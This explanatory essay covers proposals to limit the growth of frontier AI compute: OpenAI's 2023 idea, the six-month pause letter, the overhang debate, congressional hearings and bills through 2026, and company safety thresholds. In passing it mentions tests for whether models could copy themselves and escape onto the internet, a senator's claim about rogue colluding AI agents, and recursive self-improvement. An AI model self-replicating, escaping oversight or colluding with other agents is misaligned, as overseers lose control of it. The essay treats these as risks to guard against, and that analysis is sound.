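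His evidence was an April talk in which Brockman defended OpenAI's step-by-step releases by warning of the overhang that builds up while developers hold back. Romero accepted the argument and asked why it didn't apply to OpenAI's own proposal. OpenAI could have answered that a permanent limit backed by an agency would never have to end in a sudden release, but it did not discuss overhang in the May post.

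Commenters on LessWrong raised the same question. One found it "bonkers crazy" that OpenAI thought the best thing it could do was make AI more capable as fast as possible. Another, trying to make the best case for the company, argued that if one cautious developer stops, a less cautious one will soon pick up the unused chips and ideas. He called this logic "obviously self-serving, but actually pretty solid". He noted that it applies only when a developer stops alone, because good regulation would slow everyone. But he thought that getting the whole world to "slow and meter progress" would be even harder than making AI safe. If he was right, OpenAI was either hoping for the harder of the two tasks to succeed or suggesting a limit it didn't expect to see adopted.

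Soroush Pour defended OpenAI in that discussion, citing the sentence on a yearly rate as proof that the company had openly raised the idea of slowing down. He thought OpenAI was trying to be safe while staying near the front, where it believed it would have the most influence, and that the May post was meant to create conditions in which it could slow down without making things worse. His reading is consistent with the Charter. But staying near the front was also good for business, so the company's behavior alone could not show which motive came first.

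A commenter on LessWrong argued that a for-profit corporation could hardly promise to limit its future prospects. OpenAI's February post had offered an answer to this, saying that the company capped its shareholders' returns and that its nonprofit parent could override commercial interests for the sake of safety. Another commenter replied that the cap was too high to make much difference, and that investors might sue if OpenAI admitted to slowing down even a little.

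Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, mocked the claim that nobody could stop superintelligence, noting that it came from "the guy currently building the thing". Mowshowitz, who quoted him, thought that if the claim was true, that was largely OpenAI's fault. OpenAI replied that many others were also building superintelligence and that the benefits would be enormous. It may have been right about the competition. If so, a collective limit would be more useful, because one company could do little by itself, but also harder to negotiate.

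Some also suspected that OpenAI wanted rules it could shape. Romero observed that existing regulators could deal with current problems, so the possibility of superintelligence seemed to be the only reason to create a new agency, which OpenAI could then influence. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* that some policymakers called Altman's tour of world capitals that spring a smokescreen that would distract from harms AI was already causing, such as invasions of privacy. However, OpenAI had written that the risks of today's AI needed attention too, and its proposed exemption for smaller models is some evidence that it wasn't planning to burden newcomers.

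Whether the growth limit would have served OpenAI's interests depends on details the company left out. In May 2023, OpenAI had the strongest public model. A limit on the frontier alone would have held it back while Google and Anthropic caught up, so a company acting only out of self-interest would have been unlikely to suggest one. Separate allowances for each company, all growing at the same rate, would have protected OpenAI's lead by law.

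A more cynical theory, also from Chau, was that talk of danger was advertising, because warning that a product may take over the world also makes it sound impressive. Alexander was unsure whether this was too cynical, since OpenAI had expressed concern about safety from its founding in 2015. Altman had written in favor of regulating superintelligence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Romero concluded that he was sincere but overconfident. Altman's early writing is evidence that he believed in the danger, but weaker evidence about whether he expected anyone to adopt a yearly limit.

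### Altman's later remarks

After the May post, Altman kept talking about international oversight. Two days later, he said that some global rules would probably be appropriate if anyone figured out how to build a superintelligence, and that the world should treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023). On 6 June, in Abu Dhabi, he again suggested an agency like the IAEA, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). Six days later, in Tokyo, he said his tour had left him "quite optimistic" about global coordination, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023).

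OpenAI could pursue the third idea in the May post without anyone's agreement, and it soon did. In July it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever, to work out within four years how to keep a superintelligence under control, and promised the team 20% of its compute. This promise covered how OpenAI divided its compute and did not limit how fast the total could grow. Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company should stop building more capable systems while the team worked on the problem.

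In November, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman said that current technology didn't need heavy regulation. But "at some point", when a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world, people might want "collective global supervision" and collective decisions, according to Fortune's *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (2023). He also said he didn't want regulators to go after startups or open-source models, or to favor leading companies like his own. Those levels of output are the closest he came in these remarks to naming a trigger for supervision, and the first resembles the May forecast that AI could do a large corporation's work within ten years. If supervision began only at that level, it might not start until about 2033.

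Altman did not give a figure for the yearly limit, explain how it would work or withdraw it in any of these reported remarks. OpenAI may have returned to the idea in 2023 or 2024 in statements that the press did not cover. In 2026 it returned to the idea of an agency when it joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

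## How did the six-month pause letter use OpenAI's proposal?

About a month after OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, quoted the suggestion in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need to get independent review before training and agree to limit compute growth. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." It then made a different request, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

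The institute didn't explain how it got from a growth limit to a halt. A halt was easier to explain to the public and didn't require anyone to negotiate a rate or a starting size first. It was also much stricter in the short run, because a growth limit would have let OpenAI start on a somewhat larger model. In 2026, OpenAI was still writing "at some point in the future" in its response to a letter from employees of leading laboratories, which Mowshowitz covered in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

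The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that made AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up new regulators and start tracking large pools of computing power. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that all this would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would build the political will to do it.

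By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had advised the institute's staff on the text. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who had both criticized OpenAI's plans. The institute's list of prominent signatories included three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the first days people added false names, so the institute tightened its checks.

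### The replies

Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video link to an event at MIT. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) described this as one of his only public responses. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said it was not and would not be for some time. He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety problems the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

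Altman was right that the pause letter lacked detail. It specified no amount of compute and no test for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". But OpenAI's own sentence on compute growth had been just as vague. At the end of May, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the statement's 22 words hardly contained more nuance than the pause letter. The statement needed less nuance, though, because it didn't ask anyone to stop training.

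In April, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported Altman's prediction that the age of giant models was ending. If he was right, OpenAI would have given up little by agreeing to limit its compute growth. The company later trained the very large GPT-4.5.

Other critics rejected the idea of a pause altogether. Fortune (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called it "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already helping people in education and health care, and that governments, which alone could enforce a moratorium, should not halt technologies they didn't understand. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, thought the letter fed the hype around AI.

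Bengio explained why he signed the letter in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. In his view, commercial competition had become much fiercer since ChatGPT, and less cautious companies had an advantage. He suspected that many people inside those companies hoped for rules that applied to everyone. He worried most about people misusing the technology, for example to manipulate elections, and distanced himself from much of what others had written about the very long term. He had little hope that companies would slow down, but he compared the effort to fighting climate change, where every step in the right direction helps, and he wanted to start a public debate.

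### The six months that followed

No leading developer is known to have announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, so a six-month pause starting then would have ended in late September.

OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in April, so for a while it did roughly what the letter asked without agreeing to it. It kept developing products based on GPT-4. The Decoder (2023) reported that by June the newly formed Google DeepMind team was working on Gemini, a model meant for a wide range of products. People outside Google couldn't tell whether Gemini would count as more powerful than GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, though neither was a clear advance on GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

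The lack of a clearly stronger model by September is poor evidence that the letter worked. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

### How a pause differs from a growth limit

Some people who wanted AI to slow down doubted that a single pause would achieve much. They would have preferred a more continuous process in which developers repeatedly made models slightly larger and then stopped to test them. Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, favored a compute limit that moved over time, with a panel of experts who could authorize larger runs. In *Compute Thresholds*, listed under the Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* tag, David Dalrymple proposed a limit that would rise slightly every calendar day to avoid a shock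 at the end of a pause. Under his proposal, an international board could also lower the limit quickly if someone found a way to get more out of the same compute.

Under a limit of 2x a year, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 40% more compute than GPT-4 by the end of September 2023. The letter would have allowed no model more powerful than GPT-4 until then, and set no limit after that. It also set no maximum length for the pause, which could have lasted for years if companies had to wait for protocols that made AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

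The institute wanted to restrict how powerful models were, while OpenAI's February sentence was about compute. In its FAQ, the institute called total training compute a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't give a number, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so competitors could not have known exactly what the threshold was. The proxy has also become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how a later stage of training that improves a model's reasoning can add a lot of capability for little compute. A future model might therefore stay far below a compute threshold and still be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to cover.

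To enforce either a pause or a limit on yearly growth, inspectors would have to find large training runs, ideally before they finished. A pause is simpler to check because its limit stays fixed. Over several years, though, more and more developers can afford runs above a fixed limit, so a rising limit would leave inspectors with fewer runs to watch.

The pause would also have hurt different companies than a growth limit would. OpenAI was probably the only company that could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 within six months, so the pause would have let competitors narrow its lead. Gloor noted that under some growth limits, the leading companies would keep models trained with more compute than anyone would be allowed to use for several years.

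### The overhang argument

The main technical objection to a pause is that it creates an overhang. While large training runs are on hold, factories keep making faster chips, companies can keep buying them, and researchers keep testing new methods on small models. A sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends is more dangerous than the same progress spread over time, because researchers learn to control a strong model partly by correcting the faults of a slightly weaker one.

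Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, estimated how much hardware improvements would speed up AI systems during a pause. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one.

Over six months, the same trend gives an improvement of only about 15%. Training runs grow mostly because companies spend more on them. If companies also saved the money they had planned to spend during a six-month pause, and the frontier would otherwise have grown 4x a year, the first run after the pause could be twice the size of the last one before it. The overhang argument is therefore fairly weak against the letter's pause, but much stronger against one that lasts for years.

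AI Impacts added two conditions, that the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and that developers can then catch up. A sudden end is plausible, because a law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government can repeal it after a scare about a foreign rival. Catching up is harder than it sounds, because a 10^28 FLOP run goes better if the team did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before, and a company that has had no new models to sell has less money for the next one. AI Impacts preferred a gradually rising ceiling over one that expires.

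### Would a growth limit avoid the jump?

A growth limit on compute would handle new methods fairly well, because developers could use a better method as soon as they found it, in the largest run allowed that year. Under a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, they could not have used it to advance the frontier. Some methods only become worthwhile in larger runs, so a few would still have to wait under a growth limit.

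Chips are a bigger problem, because a sudden repeal of the limit would make the accumulated computing capacity available for training. Suppose the largest run may grow 2x a year while the world's total computing capacity grows 2.6x, the rate that Epoch AI reported for 2026. After six years, the ratio of total capacity to the largest permitted run would be nearly five times what it was at the start. A limit of 2.6x a year would keep that ratio constant, and the largest runs would still grow much more slowly than they do now.

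This assumes that chip makers ignore the limit. They might build fewer chips if companies could no longer use as many in one run, which would reduce the overhang. But companies also buy chips to run models for customers, and they could later switch many of those chips to training. Governments could prevent the buildup by limiting chip production too. Belrose thought this would be much harder politically, because consumer electronics and scientific computing use the same kinds of chip.

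The result also depends on how long companies keep raising their spending. Gloor distinguished a "ramp-up" phase, in which budgets grow, from a later phase in which the leading company spends as much as it is willing to and training runs grow only because chips get cheaper. He argued that if dangerous AI arrives during the ramp-up, racing now mostly makes it arrive sooner, and that racing makes the transition smoother only if dangerous AI comes later. He thought slowing down too late could not be undone, while slowing down too early might be fine.

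Belrose's two phases suggest how a growth limit could end without a sudden jump in training compute. Suppose that without a limit, the frontier would grow 4x a year for three years, and then 1.3x a year as chips improve at the rate he gave. Under a 2x limit, it would be only an eighth as large after three years. It would then catch up during the eighth year, when both would be about 230 times larger than at the start. Governments could then drop the limit without affecting training runs.

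Belrose anticipated the idea of ending a restriction gradually. She objected that, as the restriction eases, the hardware developers may legally use improves faster than it would have without the restriction. This happens in the example, where the permitted frontier doubles every year from year three to year eight, while the unrestricted one would have grown by only about a third. However, the unrestricted frontier would already have grown 4x a year in the first three years, so the limit still prevents the fastest growth. Her more serious objection was that she didn't expect governments to design a careful schedule and keep to it.

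### The September 2023 debate

Belrose's essay was part of a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The debate began on 16 September 2023, shortly before the letter's six months would have run out. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter. Alexander, who summarized the debate, wrote that the organizers still couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for various other positions.

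Belrose also argued that a pause would damage safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought most of their theory from those years had failed. This criticism applies less to a growth limit because researchers would get a somewhat stronger model every year. Her warning that AI work would move to countries with looser rules applies at least as much, because those countries could gain on the others for as long as the limit lasted, whereas a short pause would give them only a few months.

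David Manheim wanted a regulator to examine new frontier models for signs of danger, and a pause only until the regulator was ready. Supporters of such plans could call a national pause a stop-gap on the way to an international agreement. Belrose replied in the comments that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee an agreement, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing without one.

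Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. He argued that temporary bans often become permanent, and his examples included bans on above-ground nuclear tests and several kinds of genetic engineering. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power program for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A longer AI pause would also create a larger overhang, giving governments another reason not to lift it. A growth limit would not require a single decision to restart, though a government could still freeze the limit at one year's level.

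People also disagreed about timing. Alexander described a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study. The risk is that nobody recognizes that moment. A growth limit already in force wouldn't depend on recognizing it, but much of the delay would come in years when AI was less dangerous and extra time was less useful.

After the debate, Manheim wrote that many opponents had been arguing against something different from what supporters had in mind. Barnett had persuaded him that governments were more likely to adopt a naive, fixed-length pause than he had thought. He also accepted Belrose's view that the two sides mostly shared values but disagreed about what AI would do.

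## What did Altman ask of Congress, and what has Congress proposed?

On 16 May 2023, six days before OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on frontier capability, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He asked for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. He did not mention a limit on growth in his prepared statement or his answers. Most federal proposals since then have also concerned who may build or release a powerful model and what tests it must pass first. No draft bill included a power to limit capability growth until December 2026.

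### "King or queen for a day"

Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses to name two or three rules they would make. Altman first proposed a new agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the results.

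Altman's request was a little softer in his written statement, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capability. Registration is weaker than licensing because a company that only has to register can go ahead even if the government objects to its model.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would be. Altman said the easiest way to set one, though perhaps not the best, was by the amount of compute that went into a model. He said the figure would have to change over time, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Less capable models would face lighter rules, so as not to stop startups, researchers and open-source developers.

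Altman's movable compute threshold would have determined which developers needed a license. It would not have limited growth, because a licensed developer could have trained a model with a hundred times that much compute. He also cited the small number of advanced chip suppliers as a reason to think the United States could get other countries to accept common standards.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months. Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six. He thought audits and safety standards were the right approach, not a "calendar clock pause", because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. But he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to stop. The subcommittee's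 chairman, Richard Blumenthal, did not want a moratorium either, and said the rest of the world would not wait.

A growth limit would have answered Altman's own objection fairly well, since it has no end date after which someone has to decide what to do next. OpenAI published the idea the following Monday, so he had probably already thought about it. He may have left it out because he saw it as a matter for an international agreement rather than for Congress, but this is a guess.

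### What Marcus and Montgomery thought of licensing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, supported creating an agency. He wanted a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, in which a company would have to make a case that its product was safe before releasing it to 100 million people. The agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but told Hawley that he supported its spirit more than its exact request. The moratorium he cared about was on releasing systems widely before anyone had shown them to be safe, which would not have limited the growth of training runs.

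Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Under her approach, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would need fewer rules than a system that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, even if the same model ran both. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Altman and Marcus agreed with him at once. Montgomery wanted to build on existing regulators and, when Graham pressed her, said she didn't think a new agency was necessary.

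Her approach works well for harms that depend on where a company uses a model, but it does much less about models that are dangerous before anyone sells them. The people who wanted to slow AI down worried most about such models.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a law that would have created an independent oversight body. Companies would have had to register with it to get a license if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

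To get and keep a license, a company would have had to manage risks, test its models before release, keep control of its training data and report harmful incidents. The oversight body would have been able to audit applicants. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, did not cover AI.

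The one-page outline didn't specify an amount of compute or a test score, so a regulator would have had to define "sophisticated." GPT-4 was also a poor long-term reference point, because models of that size soon became much easier to train.

The senators held a hearing on the outline a few days later. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, welcomed the idea of licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, warned that no country or company controlled a chokepoint for AI development. If he was right, both licensing and a growth limit would need foreign cooperation. But Nvidia sold most AI chips, and the American government was already treating those chips as a chokepoint.

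### Permission and speed

A license determines whether a particular company may train or release a particular model, while a growth limit applies to everyone, including a company that has passed every test. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline put no limit on how fast a licensed company could increase its compute.

Licensing can still cause delay. If a regulator took three months to review each model before release, the public would get every model three months late, but the delay would not grow, because the company could train the next model during the review. Under a growth limit, the delay gets longer every year. A review before *training* could cause a longer delay than one before release, especially if companies had to apply again for every large run.

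A licensing agency could enforce a growth limit by refusing a license to any company whose next training run is more than twice the size of its last. Altman's proposed agency could conveniently have done this if Congress had given it the power. Blumenthal told the witnesses in May that companies would "run circles around" any such agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

### Capture and open models

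The most common objection to licensing was regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Hawley raised it in May, saying that this usually happened to agencies, and asked whether it would be better to let people sue. Marcus supported an agency but also worried about capture. He thought rules could become a kind of greenwashing that did little except keep out small companies, which could not afford to comply.

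IBM went further that September and opposed licensing outright, arguing that it would strengthen a few large incumbents. Both IBM and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the matter, IBM because it promoted open models and was well behind OpenAI. But the argument about costs doesn't depend on who makes it. A fixed bill for lawyers and audits is a much larger share of a startup's budget than of Microsoft's.

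Altman replied by pointing to the threshold, which he wanted set so that the rules applied to OpenAI and its closest competitors. He said that fewer companies at the frontier would be easier to watch, but he also saw a danger in concentrating so much power in a few companies. Blumenthal and Hawley added conflict-of-interest rules to stop the oversight body's staff from moving back and forth between the regulator and the industry. These measures are reasonable protections for a new company with a small model, but they don't help a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would need a license as soon as it got close.

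Open models raise another problem for licensing, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and change it, and withdrawing the developer's license doesn't bring the copies back. Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model during development, any more than a computer maker can guarantee what its customers will do. He expected strict controls on development to concentrate power in the companies and governments that kept access, and he preferred to regulate how models are used. Supporters of licensing conclude instead that open models must be checked before release, because nobody can recall them afterward.

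A growth limit would avoid some of this. Small and open developers far below the frontier would not need permission, and officials would make fewer individual decisions that companies could influence. The leading companies would instead lobby over the permitted growth rate.

### What became of the framework

Congress did not enact the framework. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers who don't take part from releasing systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

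OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the security policy think tank CSIS. By 2025, the paper says, federal officials had become more worried about overregulation and had opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

Altman's views had changed too by 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about how the United States could win the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". He still accepted some regulation, but said he had become more afraid that it would go too far.

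Altman's 2023 and 2025 answers don't flatly contradict each other, because Cruz asked about something broader than the agency Altman had requested in 2023. But a license that a company needs before releasing a model is a form of prior approval. Altman volunteered that idea in 2023, and in 2025 he didn't suggest a narrower version for the most powerful models, the ones he had wanted to license.

OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* said a federal system could build on developers' existing pre-release testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued, much as Blumenthal had about agencies in general, that a testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep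 up with every frontier release. The institute also asked why OpenAI wanted a new industry of private assessors when there were only about five frontier laboratories, and suggested that the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently itself.

### How Congress came back to the subject

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the first large bipartisan draft AI bill of 2026, the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft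 the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the override was sweeping enough to make the draft harmful on balance.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), with four cosponsors from both parties. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that going from a 269-page draft to a bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the original version required independent audits and transparency reports.

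In a press release on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argued that AI was hard to measure and changed faster than any law could. He therefore wanted competing private verifiers, accountable for results, instead of detailed rules fixed in statute. This argument also counts against writing a yearly growth rate into law, though Congress could let a regulator set the figure.

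By September, pressure for binding rules had grown. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff of California argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should put independent monitors inside every leading AI company. He wrote that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

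Three days later, a group of organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter did not ask for a pause or a limit on growth, although one signatory, the Future of Life Institute, had called in 2023 for an immediate halt to training beyond GPT-4. The groups described their requests as a minimum, so they may well have wanted more.

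Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if a judge found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic soon promised to revise it.

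### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had at the start of December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

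| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Government may block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |
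| Power to limit growth | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to what Altman requested in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Two years later, he called that kind of system disastrous. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It had also lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him.

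The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but not a limit on compute growth. Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before a system went into wide use. She also wanted outsiders to check the work and Utah to be able to make its own rules. Beyer's office released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

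### The power to limit capability growth

The draft would let CAISI make companies state, and then keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to the "inputs" used to build frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues write that these powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

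The clause covers both of OpenAI's suggestions from 2023. A bound on the rate of growth in capabilities is nearly what the company described in May of that year. The clause also covers inputs, the most obvious of which is compute, so CAISI could limit the growth of compute, as OpenAI suggested in February. The wording on inputs isn't confined to a rate, so CAISI could apparently also require a fixed ceiling on the compute in a training run, or limit some other input, such as the number of AI agents working on the next model.

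The quoted wording doesn't specify a growth rate, a unit of capability or a period over which to measure growth. CAISI would therefore have to find a way to measure capability growth, which nobody managed in 2023, or limit compute instead. It would at least have better information than an outside regulator, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally.

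Read literally, the proposal would have companies specify their own bounds and then keep to them. CAISI would in practice set the limit if it could reject bounds that were too loose. Otherwise, a company might promise to grow no more than 10x a year and carry on as before. Even if all the bounds were strict, they might differ between companies, so a developer with a looser bound could overtake a rival with a tighter one. OpenAI's 2023 idea of a collective limit would avoid that.

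Hashim and colleagues don't name any finding that CAISI would have to make before imposing bounds. The power to stop a model is more clearly tied to danger, since the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and Jacobs described the emergency power as one for a "serious and immediate danger". A growth limit is most useful before an emergency, so a strict requirement to prove imminent harm would defeat its purpose. But a power with no test would be easier to abuse, for example against a company that had annoyed the administration, and courts might be less willing to uphold its use.

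Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If the power to limit compute growth is one of them, CAISI could not use it until the summer of 2028, even if the law passed in January 2027. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest training run would by then be about 11 times bigger than when the law passed.

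Congress is unlikely to pass a bill that soon. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help the two bills with only Democratic sponsors get hearings. But a bill would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and one Republican representative has so far put her name to a draft that could limit how fast AI improves.

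## Why did companies adopt safety thresholds instead of growth limits?

While Congress debated licenses, the leading AI companies wrote rules for themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer names dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and commits to add safeguards or stop if they appear. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, four months after OpenAI had suggested a yearly limit on frontier capability. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI.

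### How a safety threshold works

The idea of safety thresholds came from ARC Evals, the testing project now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a developer should decide in advance: which abilities would make it unsafe to keep scaling, what protections those abilities require, how to test for them, whether to pause if protections lag behind abilities, and how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments.

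One of METR's examples is a model that could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent anyone from getting this help from the model or stealing it. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to protect the model as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

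Anthropic (2023) turned this into a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until its security could probably keep out criminal hackers, and not to release one until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed. It also promised to pause training if its safety work fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

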